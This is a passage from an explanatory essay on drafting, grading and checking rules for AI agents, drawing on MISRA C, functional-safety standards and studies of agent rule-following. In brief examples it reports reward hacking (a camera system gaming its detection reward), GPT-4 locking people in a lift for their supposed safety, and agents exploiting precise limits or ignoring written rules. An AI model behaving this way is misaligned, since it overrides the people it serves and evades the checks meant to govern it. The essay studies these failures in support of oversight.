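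The record lists four alternatives, with the reasons each would be worse. Changing the processor, for example, would have cost about $250,000. A software team leader raised the request on 14 March 2015 and the engineering director approved it on 12 April.

Most deviations match a situation that engineers have met before. To shorten the four-week wait in these cases, MISRA lets a project agree in advance on "permits", each describing a situation in which a violation is acceptable. The programmer still files a record but can refer to the permit for most of the argument. MISRA also publishes some permits of its own.

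MISRA acknowledges that the freedom to deviate is easy to abuse, so it rules out deviations that are for a developer's convenience, that have a reasonable alternative, or that lack the consent of a designated technical authority. The last condition matters most for AI agents, because an agent that could approve its own exceptions would in effect have no rules.

### How the early editions went wrong

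According to MISRA, seven main authors wrote the first edition of MISRA C, published in 1998, and more than 30 people from eight countries commented on a draft. Many of its rules were still ambiguous. *Language subsetting in an industrial context* (Hatton, 2005) cites a comparison in which checking tools gave very different results on that edition. Some rules were wrong because their authors had misunderstood the official definition of C.

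The rewrite took about three years. Its aims included removing the ambiguity and keeping the wording simple, and Hatton concluded that it achieved neither. The document grew from 69 pages to 111 and from 127 rules to 141. Hatton could set up only about 80% of the 2004 edition in a checking tool, because significant ambiguities remained. Within that 80%, a second tool produced no unexpected results, which suggests that tools give consistent results once the wording is precise enough to program.

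The section on converting numbers from one type to another shows how an attempt at precision can backfire. Its purpose is simply to prevent automatic conversions from losing significant bits or changing whether a number is signed. Yet it runs to more than 12 pages and uses invented terms, including "complex expression", which clashed with the complex numbers that a newer version of C had introduced. Its rules also banned `float32 = 1.5;`, a harmless line that stores the number 1.5.

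Hatton had published a competing set of rules, so he was not a neutral judge. He also calculated that correcting every reported violation could introduce more faults than it removed, which is a more serious criticism than ambiguity. But MISRA's later changes suggest that he was right about the wording. Bagnara and colleagues, two of whom sit on MISRA working groups, write that the 2012 edition made the guidelines more precise and different tools much more likely to agree.

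One of the repairs was the "amplification", a passage under a rule's headline that specifies what the headline covers. In May 2025, a forum user was still asking about a 2008 C++ rule on where a `goto` may jump (mshawa, 2025, *MISRA C++ 2008 Rule 6-1-1 Clarification*). The 2012 edition of MISRA C has a rule with the same headline, but its amplification answers the question by treating a branch of a `switch` statement as a block even if the branch has no braces.

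MISRA has never really stopped clarifying its C guidelines. LDRA's *MISRA C 2025 the whys and wherefores of whats new* lists 79 changes to guidelines in the current edition, 57 of which are informative or editorial. Anyone drafting rules for AI objectives should expect the first edition to be ambiguous and plan for a second.

### Plain language, templates and formal languages

People can write rules for an AI in plain language, in a structured template, or in a formal language that software can execute. The shop owner can write plain-language rules and the model can read them, but readers disagree about what such rules mean.

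*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) turned 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into rules, then asked five openly available models whether responses in real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, the models disagreed on more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they disagreed on more than 85%. These principles are broad by design, and a single dissenting model counted as disagreement, so a carefully drafted rule would probably produce much more agreement.

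A template makes the author answer questions that are easy to forget. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) proposes a "behaviour contract" with headings for what the agent must and must not do, and for when it should ask a question, withhold an answer or hand the case to a person. The contract also names an owner and records whether it has been approved. Rules keep their numbers permanently, so new editions don't need a conversion table like the one added to the 2004 edition of MISRA C, which renumbered every rule.

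Song's contract also separates missing information from a negative answer. In one example, a program has to find 600 kW of power at two data centres, and the record for one of them is missing. A common programming shortcut treats the missing figure as zero, so the program reports a shortage of 200 kW that may not exist. A version that follows the contract reports that it lacks evidence and names the site with the missing record. The complaints agent needs the same distinction so that it doesn't conclude that a customer never ordered anything when the order system is down.

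The evidence for the template is thin. The data-centre example did not involve a language model, and Song made up the figures in the only other case study, as Song acknowledges. Nobody has yet compared deployers who use the template with those who do not.

Formal languages work best for the parts of an objective that are already numbers or lists. *Agent Contracts* (2026) defines a contract with permitted skills, a budget and an expiry time. Under such a contract, an agent engaged for data analysis could not make payments, even if it had technical access to the payment tool. Amini, Benajiba and colleagues (2025) present a format from Oracle in *Open Agent Specification (Agent Spec)* that lets developers define an agent once and run it in different software frameworks. They tested it in four frameworks on three benchmarks. But the format standardizes how an agent is built, so an agent with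 a vague instruction like "Be fair with refunds" would still satisfy it.

*Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (Prifti, De Meo and Provetti, 2026) presents a language for stating which checks an agent's work must pass and when a person has to approve it. It also reports a test of whether the form of an instruction matters. Coding agents received the same advice in several forms, which was essentially to fix bugs with the smallest change that works. The advice made no significant difference when it was given as prose. When software checked each fix against the advice and sent back those that failed, the agents solved 14 to 20 percentage points more tasks than with the prose, depending on the run.

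However, the formal language did not produce the gain. On 191 tasks, a plain program running the same checks reached 59.7% and the formal-language version reached 60.7%, a difference well within chance. The language is meant to guarantee that an agent cannot skip a step, but this benchmark could not measure the value of that guarantee.

Authors can also write rules in plain language and have a model translate them. *VIGIL* (2026) does this for policies that govern an agent's skills, and instructs the model to mark a rule "Unsupported" if it cannot tie the rule to the available actions and conditions. Authors can apply the same test themselves without running the translation. For example, "Be fair with refunds" would presumably be marked "Unsupported".

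### Try the rule on two readers

Monperrus suggests testing a specification for ambiguity by giving it to two engineers, or to two independent models, and comparing how their programs behave externally. Any difference points to something the specification left open. Monperrus also recommends keeping a specification under 1,500 words and describing what the system does without prescribing how.

These are rules of thumb. In the experiment, Claude Code built an agent from 926 words, and that agent then built another from the same words. This did not really test the idea, because the first builder had made the second.

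*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) provides better evidence. It tested twelve leading models on more than 300,000 scenarios that forced a choice between two values. Models violated their makers' specifications 5 to 13 times as often in the scenarios where they disagreed with each other most. Hard cases could cause both the disagreement and the violations, so this result does not prove that bad wording was to blame. Still, an author looking for unclear rules should start with the scenarios where models disagree most.

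With more than two readers, the author can put a number on the disagreement. He and colleagues use entropy:

D = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

where p(y) is the share of readers who give the answer y. With logarithms to base 2, D is 0 when five readers agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two. The author can average D over a set of cases and rewrite the rules that score highest. He and colleagues automated such rewriting and found that it made verdicts more consistent. Their simulated readers for that step were one model following 12 different instructions on how to interpret a rule.

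Readers can agree and still be wrong. Two models trained on similar text may misread a rule in the same way, for example by both deciding to refund everybody. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) warns that a model asked about a disputed word in a law can settle on one meaning, present it as fact and leave out the alternatives. At least one reader should therefore be a person, ideally someone who handles complaints.

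### One refund rule in three drafts

Suppose the owner of the invented shop begins with this:

**Draft 1.** Be fair with refunds.

The rule is short and applies to every complaint, including kinds that nobody has thought of, but readers can apply it differently. If an €80 birthday present arrived intact two days late, one reader would refund nothing, another the postage and a third the full €80. None of them would have broken the rule, so the owner could never show that the agent had got it wrong.

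**Draft 2.** Refund up to €50 if the item arrived damaged or late.

The draft now has an amount and a condition, and software can block a payment of €51. But in the two-reader test, the readers would quickly disagree. When a €60 kettle arrives broken, one reader pays €50 and another pays nothing, because "up to €50" could limit either the payment or the items that qualify. "Late" could mean an hour or a week. The draft also creates a loophole, since a customer can claim for several items in turn.

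**Draft 3.** R7 (required). When a customer asks for a refund, the agent shall pay the full price of the item if:

- the order record is available;
- this refund and all earlier refunds on the same order total €50 or less; and
- the carrier's record shows delivery more than five calendar days after the promised date, or the customer has sent a photograph of the damage.

The agent shall pass every other request to the duty manager. For any refund outside these conditions, the duty manager shall sign and date a deviation record that states the order, the amount, the reason and the alternatives considered. The reason for the rule is that investigating a small claim costs more than paying it, but somebody should look at a large or unusual one.

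| Complaint | Draft 1 | Draft 2 | Draft 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €30 mug arrives broken, with a photograph | Probably €30 | €30 | €30 |
| €60 kettle arrives broken, with a photograph | Probably €60 | €50 or nothing | Manager decides |
| €80 present arrives two days late | Anything up to €80 | €50 or nothing | Manager decides |
| Three €40 items from one order, claimed one after another, with photographs | Depends on whether the agent becomes suspicious | €120 | €40, then manager decides |
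| Order record unavailable | Agent guesses | Agent guesses | Manager decides |

For the late present, the manager might record that an €80 refund was justified because the shop's website had promised delivery by the birthday and the customer had turned down a €10 voucher. If there are many such records, the owner can issue a standing permit based on them, as MISRA does.

Draft 3 has drawbacks. It is far longer, it takes up the manager's time, and its thresholds will need updating as prices rise. Customers can still fake a photograph or split their purchases over two orders. Ordinary software can enforce the limit and check the delivery date, but judging the photograph still requires interpretation, as does judging compliance with a MISRA directive.

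*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) distinguishes contracts that leave several courses of action open from contracts that become impossible to satisfy in some unforeseen situation. The first two drafts leave several courses of action open, while Draft 3 becomes impossible to satisfy if the duty manager is ill and nobody has named a deputy.

### Detailed rules or broad principles

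Lawyers have long argued about how specific a rule should be, and both sides have a point. Detailed rules work badly in situations their writers did not foresee, and people can see exactly what they allow. Once customers learn about the €50 limit, the shop can expect many claims for €49. An agent can exploit a precise limit too, and tests by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues showed how much a ban on a particular exploit depends on knowing about the exploit beforehand.

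Supporters of detailed rules can reply that a rule need not settle every case. Draft 3 settles the common ones and sends the rest to a person, and its stated reason helps that person decide. This works only if most complaints are common cases, because the shop gains little from its agent if half of all complaints still go to the manager.

Broad principles leave more for the reader to interpret. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) asks what telling a model to be "just" tells it, since the word's meaning varies with culture, language and era. For example, He and colleagues asked GPT-4 to operate a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm. A couple who seemed unaware of a lockdown for a deadly virus wanted to go to the lobby, and GPT-4 decided to lock them in for their own safety. It later released them, reasoning that keeping them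 there risked doing more harm than good.

Models can apply even firm rules less strictly when they read them alongside many others. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) found that models judging compliance were usually more lenient about a rule when they saw it within a full set than on its own. This affected 3 of the 20 most important rules in OpenAI's Model Spec, including one about acting within an agreed scope of autonomy. A deployer who adds many pages of principles may therefore weaken the most important limits.

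Defenders of principles can answer that courts apply vague words every day. Judges have conventions for interpreting them, earlier decisions to follow and higher courts to correct them. Conventions for interpretation can also help AI models. When He and colleagues instructed their five models to interpret a rule in a particular way, such as narrowly or according to its purpose, there was generally less disagreement about the five most disputed rules, although not every instruction helped with every rule.

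The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out that instructions on interpretation are general rules too, so they also need interpreting. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* quotes him and proposes adding a varied collection of cases that people have already decided. MISRA's code examples serve much the same purpose, and the shop could attach a dozen decided complaints to "Be fair with refunds".

The choice between a broad principle and a detailed rule largely determines who decides a case that nobody foresaw. The agent decides under a broad principle, while a named person decides under a detailed rule with a deviation procedure. The agent's judgement is good enough for the tone of an apology, but when the shop cannot get a payment back, the detailed rule is better, even though it means waiting for a person to decide.

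## Set how much evidence a system needs by the harm it could do

The shop's owner has limited time to check the complaints agent and should spend most of it where a mistake would do the most damage. A clumsy apology does almost no harm, but an agent that pays false claims all night could empty the account. Functional safety standards use integrity levels to match the checks to the possible harm. Engineers analyse and grade the hazards, apply the methods each level requires, and have somebody independent assess the result.

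An owner can borrow the analysis and the grading with little change. The later steps are harder to borrow because they are meant for software that engineers write line by line from a list of requirements, and nobody builds a language model that way.

### From a hazard to a grade

In a hazard analysis, engineers examine every function, including the protective ones, since a guard that fails can itself be dangerous. The next step, according to *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), uses a few measures of risk defined in the standard. One of the standard's tables converts these measures into an integrity level, and another converts that level into safety measures.

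IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a range of failure rates. The middle column below applies to functions needed at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown. The last column applies to functions needed more often or all the time.

| SIL | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
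| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose the operators of a chemical plant expect an emergency every ten years and will tolerate an explosion once in 5,000 years. The plant's shutdown system may then fail in at most 1 of 500 emergencies, which corresponds to safety integrity level (SIL) 2.

ISO 26262 grades hazards in cars by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers rate each hazard on three scales:

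- **Severity** runs from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (injuries that may well be fatal).
- **Exposure** runs from E1 (a very rare driving situation) to E4 (more than 10% of driving time).
- **Controllability** runs from C1 (at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm) to C3 (fewer than 90% could).

Each cell of the grid gives the grades for C1, C2 and C3 in that order. QM stands for quality management and means that ordinary good practice is enough.

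| | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | QM, QM, QM | QM, QM, QM | QM, QM, A | QM, A, B |
| S2 | QM, QM, QM | QM, QM, A | QM, A, B | A, B, C |
| S3 | QM, QM, A | QM, A, B | A, B, C | B, C, D |

In the grid, the grade is A if the three numbers add up to 7, B for 8, C for 9 and D for 10.

A fault that switches off both headlights on an unlit country road could cause a fatal crash (S3), and drivers spend perhaps 5% of their time on such roads at night (E3). Most drivers could brake to a stop, but more than one in a hundred could not (C2). These ratings add up to 8, which makes the hazard ASIL B. An engineer who expected fewer drivers to stop would choose C3 and arrive at ASIL C, so the grade depends partly on a judgement about people. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains that the safety goal for a hazard inherits the hazard's grade, as does every requirement that engineers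 derive from that goal.

DO-178C, the aviation software standard, has five design assurance levels (DALs). The level for a piece of software depends on the worst thing its failure could do to the aircraft.

| Level | Worst result of a failure | Tolerated rate per flight hour | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 69 | 18 |
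| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | – | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect | – | 0 | 0 |

*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) shows one way to derive the figure of 10⁻⁹. A hundred aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulate about 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failures, there are 100 ways to lose an aircraft. For none of them to happen in the life of the fleet, each has to be rarer than about once in 10⁹ hours.

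### From a grade to methods and assessors

The grade determines which methods the standards recommend. ISO 26262 lists methods for each stage of development and marks each as highly recommended, recommended, or neither recommended nor discouraged, depending on the ASIL. IEC 61508 is similar and lets engineers reach the same SIL through different combinations of measures.

Standards also specify who must check the work. Under IEC 61508, a second person can assess a SIL 1 function, but a SIL 4 function needs an assessor from a separate organisation. The US Federal Aviation Administration delegates much of its oversight to manufacturers' own engineers, whom it approves. Rushby admits that this can look like a conflict of interest. But these engineers know their own system better than an outsider would, and the arrangement allows far more people to do the oversight.

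In aviation, Level A software is allowed to cause a failure only a hundredth as often as Level B software, yet it must meet just two more objectives and undergo a dozen more independent checks. The objectives all concern correctness, meaning whether the program does what its requirements state, and none measures how often it fails. Rushby calls this a conundrum and notes that it has received little attention.

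A relay wears out and fails at random, so engineers can estimate its failure rate. A flawed design fails from a definite cause, and the failure recurs until somebody changes the design. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report better known as TR 5469, calls this "systematic failure". Software faults are of this kind, so a SIL or DAL for software is mainly a way to choose methods, in the hope that more careful methods leave fewer faults.

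### Why these schemes fit learned systems poorly

The methods for conventional software depend on tracing each requirement to the code that implements it and the test that checks it. At Level A, engineers write tests from the requirements and then measure which branches of the code those tests exercise. An untested branch means that either a requirement is missing or the code contains something no requirement calls for.

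A learned model has no such branches to compare with the requirements. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Bureau of Indian Standards' unchanged adoption of TR 5469, describes the consequences. Training data replace the specification, so engineers have no separate statements to trace. They also cannot test each protective measure separately, because training examples added to prevent one kind of accident may weaken the model's protection against another.

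Deployers have a slight advantage over model makers here because they write separate statements. The shop's rule R7 has a number, and software can log each refund that cites it. But no part of the model corresponds to R7, so a new sentence about lost parcels might change how strictly the agent judges photographs of broken mugs. The owner could find this out only by running the agent again.

Traceability has limits even in aviation, because code can match its requirements when the requirements are wrong. Rushby reports that essentially all failures of flight software come from faulty requirements and none from programming errors. This is a reason for guidance on AI objectives to require evidence about the objective itself as well as about how faithfully the agent follows it.

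### How many trials it takes to establish a failure rate

If an owner can't inspect the agent, the alternative is to test it. Suppose the owner wants to show that it pays a wrong refund in fewer than 1 in 10,000 complaints. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no wrong refund in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, an agent exactly at the limit must have no more than a 5% chance of passing by luck:

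(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

So the owner needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, which is roughly 3 divided by the target rate. One wrong refund raises the requirement to about 47,400 trials, and two raise it to about 63,000.

The test can also reject good agents. An agent that errs in 1 of 20,000 complaints, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a mistake.

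A shop that gets 100 complaints a day would need 300 days to collect 30,000. Simulating complaints is faster, but somebody still has to decide whether each refund was right, which takes 1,000 hours at two minutes each. A second model could do the judging. But if it misses half of the wrong refunds, finding none in 30,000 complaints only supports the claim that at most 1 in 5,000 leads to a wrong refund.

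The trials also have to contain the same mix of complaints that the agent will handle. This is hard to ensure when strangers choose the inputs. If a customer finds a trick and posts it online, the next hundred complaints may all use it. Wrong refunds would then arrive in clusters, which breaks the assumption of independence.

Worse, the calculation applies to one fixed combination of model, instructions and tools. Strictly speaking, the count goes back to zero if the model maker releases a new version on day 200. The same is true after a small change to the prompt, even though most behaviour probably stays the same. TR 5469 warns that continually improving a model undermines the testing meant to demonstrate its safety, because the model's behaviour moves away from what the engineers tested.

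The owner can save some work by keeping the old complaints, running the new version on them, and having a person judge only the cases where the decision changed. This is a sensible check for new faults, but weaker evidence of a failure rate if the owner has been adjusting the prompt to get those same complaints right. TR 5469 recommends keeping test data independent of training data for a similar reason.

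No one could reach aviation's target by testing. A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years for one aircraft. Rushby draws on earlier work to show how evidence of correctness can fill part of the gap. The idea is to estimate the probability that the software is perfect, in the sense that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. Then

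P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect)

Nuclear regulators assume that protection software is imperfect, so they set the first term to 1 and typically require tests showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If they accepted that good engineering leaves a 1 in 10 chance that the software is imperfect, tests would only have to show a failure rate below 1 in 100. By the calculation above, that would cut the number of trials from about 3,000 to about 300.

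For a language model, the first term is practically 1, so the formula doesn't reduce the testing needed. It helps a great deal with a short piece of ordinary software that blocks large payments. Suppose tests show that the agent attempts an excessive refund in fewer than 1 in 1,000 complaints, and reviewers put the chance of a flaw in the blocking software at 1 in 100. Multiplying the two gives 1 in 100,000. Reaching that figure takes a careful review and 3,000 trials, instead of the 300,000 that trials alone would require. The weak point is the 1 in 100, which is the reviewers' opinion. Rushby doubts that even Level A software deserves the confidence its record seems to justify, and estimates its chance of imperfection at perhaps 1 in 10,000.

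### What the AI standards require

TR 5469 was the first general attempt to fit AI into functional safety. It classifies each use of AI in two ways, one of which is a usage level that describes the AI's role. At A1, the AI can make automated decisions inside a safety-related system. At A2, it works inside one without making such decisions, for example in diagnostics. B1 and B2 cover AI that engineers use only during development. At C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, and at D, it is separated well enough that it cannot affect the safety function.

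The technology class describes how far existing methods apply. Engineers can develop a Class I component under existing standards, while a Class II component needs additional methods. No known methods reduce the risk of a Class III component enough. One product can contain components of different classes. For example, the code libraries under a neural network may be Class I while the network itself is Class II or III.

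Level D is the exception, because existing methods are enough there whatever the class. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) uses this exception. Its AI predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread and shows the prediction to operators. An independent, conventional system carries out any emergency shutdown, so a wrong prediction doesn't disable it.

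TR 5469 is better at describing problems with objectives than at solving them, and it contains no procedure for writing a better objective. It states that AI projects can begin with vague goals, which undermine even the definition of tolerable safety because the goal determines what counts as a safety function. It also describes reward hacking, using the example of a camera system that is rewarded for detecting people and so follows the same people around while missing events elsewhere. The suggested remedies include an independent system that verifies the claimed reward. The report also states that accuracy is generally not enough to establish safety.

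A company also cannot get a certificate for following ISO/IEC TR 5469. Nemko Digital's *ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024*, a guide from a firm that sells certification support, says the report is informative, meaning it sets no requirements, and does not link its categories to safety integrity levels (SILs).

A successor that sets requirements is being developed. ISO/IEC registered the first part of the TS 22440 series as a project in May 2024. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as requirements to be used with existing functional safety standards. Part 2 gives guidance and Part 3 contains examples. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, AI specialists and functional safety specialists are writing the series together. Voting and comments on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. A committee draft normally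 goes through another ballot, so the full series is unlikely to appear before 2027. The published scopes cover risk factors, methods and system architecture, but do not mention how to write an objective.

Carmakers have had their own document since December 2024. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, extends ISO 26262 to AI components. ISO 26262 doesn't cover how well a system performs when nothing has malfunctioned. ISO/PAS 8800 also builds on ISO 21448, which fills much of that gap by covering functions that work as designed but not well enough, such as a camera that cannot see a pedestrian in low sun.

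ISO/PAS 8800 comes closest to dealing with objectives directly, because it has a chapter on deriving safety requirements for the AI component. Those requirements start from hazards that engineers have identified for the whole vehicle, but the document does not cover hazard analysis. A team that missed a hazard at the vehicle level could follow the chapter and still train the component for the wrong objective. The document also covers revalidating and reapproving a model after retraining.

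A stricter vehicle standard may follow. *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (王, 2026) reports that Chinese and American experts are leading an international project to turn general principles into measurable targets. Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, gave a maximum of one failure per 10,000 operating hours as a key figure for autonomous driving. That is ten times the highest rate in the SIL 1 band, although Li did not explain how serious an event must be to count as a failure. The limit could be tested by driving 100 cars for 300 hours each.

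### Safety cases

ISO/PAS 8800 has each project build its own argument that its system is safe, because AI applications vary too much and the technology changes too quickly for one set of detailed requirements to suit every system. The American safety organisation UL makes such an argument the central requirement of UL 4600, its standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, first published in 2020.

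A safety case consists of claims, the evidence for them, and an argument that connects the two. The shop's owner might claim that the agent cannot lose more than €500 in a day. The evidence would be the spending limit's code and test results. The argument would have to show that every payment passes through the limit, including those the agent makes by issuing a voucher. Writing the argument down makes it easier to notice gaps, such as vouchers that bypass the limit.

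UL 4600 requires the developer to define acceptable risk for the product and defend that definition, rather than setting a pass mark for safety. An independent assessor reviews the case. The standard also lists many things to consider, and developers must at least explain any they leave out. The review therefore covers the system's objective as well as the model's accuracy, so a car that obeyed its objective perfectly would still fail if the developer could not argue that the objective was safe.

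Rushby compares safety cases with ordinary standards. A safety case can fit one system precisely and accommodate new methods, whereas a standard changes slowly and may demand too much in one area and too little in another. But a standard contains the experience of a whole industry, which a single team writing a safety case lacks. After a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found that its safety case was worthless.

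Small deployers would be in the weakest position because they would have little experience and no assessor. Filling in the blanks in a short standard argument would probably work better for them than writing one from scratch. Some of the evidence could come from measures like those in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026), which include how often an agent takes an unsafe action, whether it waits for confirmation, and whether a person can interrupt it.

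### An illustration: grading the complaints agent

No standard grades agents that handle complaints by the harm they could do. TR 5469 defines harm as injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment, so it mostly doesn't cover a shop that only loses money. The shop's owner could still adapt the ISO 26262 grid, as in this invented example.

Severity is 1 for losses up to €500, 2 for larger losses and 3 for injury. Exposure is 4 for situations that arise every day and 2 for those that arise a few times a year. Controllability is 1 if the mistake is easy to correct, 2 if correcting it takes some effort, and 3 if it is usually too late to correct. The owner grades each hazard as if no protection existed, then assigns the same grade to the protection against it.

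| Hazard | Severity + exposure + controllability | Grade | Protection that takes on the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent uses the wrong tone in an apology | 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 | None | None needed |
| The agent closes a complaint that the customer still disputes | 1 + 4 + 2 = 7 | A | Software reopens the complaint when the customer replies |
| The agent tells a customer that a sparking kettle is safe to use | 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 | B | Staff handle the complaint |
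| The agent pays unjustified refunds all night | 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 | C | Software stops all payments at €500 a day |

For grade A, the owner might test the protection personally. Grade B would add a review by someone who did not design the protection. At grade C, that person would also test every branch of the code and repeat the tests after each change. The code for the daily limit is short enough to test this way in an afternoon.

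With the limit in place, the agent can still make smaller mistakes. At €50 each, wrong refunds in 1 of 10,000 complaints would cost the shop half a cent per complaint, so demanding 30,000 trials to show that the rate is that low would waste money. If the owner can accept wrong refunds in 1 of 100 complaints, which would cost up to 50 cents per complaint, about 300 trials without a failure are enough. The shop receives that many complaints in three days and can repeat the test whenever the model changes.

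The kettle case is harder, although it comes up only a few times a year. Software that searches for "sparks" or "smoke" would miss a customer who writes that the handle tingles. A second language model might catch that message, but it would then be making automated decisions in a safety function, which is usage level A1, and a large language model may well be Class III. Ordinary software can instead use the order record, which shows what the customer bought, to send every complaint about an electrical item to staff before the agent replies. Staff would then also have to handle complaints about kettles that arrived late or in the wrong colour.

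## Attach a check to each rule and test whether AI agents obey it

The shop now has a carefully worded refund rule and a graded list of hazards, but its agent may still ignore the rule. C programmers break MISRA C's rules too, but they find out within minutes by running a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it and lists the lines that break a rule. This is largely why MISRA C is practical. Rules for AI agents need a similar check, and most don't have one yet.

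### How much of MISRA C software can check

Perforce's *MISRA C:2023 Rule Enforcement* gives an idea, from one tool, of how many coding guidelines static analysis can check. Of the 221 guidelines it lists, Perforce classes 21 as impossible to enforce by static analysis. The company's analyser, Klocwork, checks 154 of the other 200 (77%), or 70% of the full list.

More than a dozen of the 46 gaps concern programs that run several sequences of instructions at once. Another is Rule 1.3, which bans all undefined behaviour. That is close to the purpose of the entire standard, and too broad for Klocwork to check. But MISRA C also bans many particular causes of undefined behaviour, and Klocwork does check the rule against one of them, shifting a 32-bit number by 32 places.

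"Enforced" is a slight overstatement, because Klocwork's total includes undecidable rules, which it can check only in part. The figure also comes from Perforce, whose product Klocwork is, and covers an edition that MISRA replaced in 2025. Even so, a programmer can use the tool to check code against most of the standard without asking a colleague, and repeated checks of the same code give the same result.

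### Rules that the platform can enforce

Unlike an analyser, the software that connects a model to files and commands can stop an action before it happens. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets a developer block a command, require approval for it, or confine the agent to certain folders and websites, none of which a sentence in a CLAUDE.md file can enforce.

Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, counted how many written security rules match one of these built-in controls. The study took 481 public CLAUDE.md files from GitHub's code search in August 2026. A program kept every line or sentence containing a word such as "must", "never" or "do not", which left 4,661 candidates. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged whether ignoring each one could harm security or privacy and, if so, whether Claude Code had a control that could apply the rule without added code. The model labelled 870 candidates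 as security rules and matched 144 of them (16.6%) to a control.

Two security practitioners labelled 180 of the candidates without seeing the model's answers or each other's. The estimate was 14.3% when a control only had to target the right command or file, and 4.4% when it had to cover the whole rule, including its conditions. Yan treats 4.4% as the main result and gives the range as about 4 to 16%.

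The difference comes from rules like "run npm publish only when cutting a release", which count as a match only on a loose reading. The command `npm publish` makes a software package public. Claude Code can block the command or ask for approval every time, but its permission rules cannot detect whether a release is under way.

Other rules are easier to classify. One real file contained the rule "do not run rails credentials", which names a command that opens an application's stored passwords. Claude Code can compare each command with that text and refuse it, so a built-in control can enforce the rule. No built-in control can enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens", because that rule depends on what the files contain, and the controls check only commands, file paths and web addresses. A team could install a scanner that searches each set of changes for text resembling a password, but someone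 has to know that the scanner is necessary, and the file doesn't indicate that.

A rule's wording doesn't reliably show whether a control enforces it either. The model found a matching control for 23% of security rules with "never" and 11% of those with "only", but the margins of error overlapped. Yan calls CLAUDE.md a "write-only channel" because developers who write a rule there aren't told whether anything will enforce it. The paper suggests that platforms show beside each rule whether a control backs it, and mark rules without one as advice.

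These percentages apply only to the rules that the program retrieved. A practitioner read 50 of the files in full and found 95 security rules, of which the program had retrieved 63 (66.3%). With so few files, the true share could be anywhere from 49% to 82%. Many of the missed rules were flat statements that contained none of the listed words, and nobody knows whether the missed rules have controls at the same rate.

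The sample isn't random, because GitHub's search returns at most 1,000 results, ranked by relevance. Of the projects sampled, 58% had no stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. On a second collection of files, the same model found matches for 25.1% of the rules, though no person checked that figure. Some teams will also have used scanners or reviews that the study could not observe, so a rule without a built-in control may still be backed by one of these.

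Perforce wrote code to check MISRA's rules, whereas Yan counted only controls that need no code, so the gap between Klocwork's 77% and Yan's 4% doesn't show that rules for agents are uncheckable. The model also estimated that added code could check another 51% of the security rules, but no person verified that estimate, and Yan warns against relying on it. Still, many of these rules plausibly lack a check mainly because nobody has written one. Guidance for AI objectives could favour rules that software can check and supply the checks with them.

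### How often agents follow written instructions

Without a control, a rule works only if the model follows it. Voria and colleagues tested whether agents follow the instructions in real projects' context files by turning those instructions into small programs that check the agents' work. They used 621 versions of these files and 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) by GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex.

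A language model extracted the instructions, and the researchers kept those that were clearly stated, concrete, and checkable from the changed files. They excluded "Run the linter" because the changed files don't show whether the agent ran the linter, a program that looks for mistakes in code.

For each remaining instruction, a second model wrote ten candidate scripts to measure compliance. It also invented ten pairs of commits, each with one commit that obeyed the instruction and one that broke it. The researchers accepted a script if it judged at least two pairs correctly and another script agreed with it on most of those pairs. They then ran each accepted script on every commit that touched a relevant type of file.

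| Stage | Instructions left |
|---|---|
| Extracted from the context files | 14,902 |
| Clear, concrete and visible in the files | 6,552 |
| Measured by an accepted script | 4,123 |
| Relevant to at least one commit | 2,053 |

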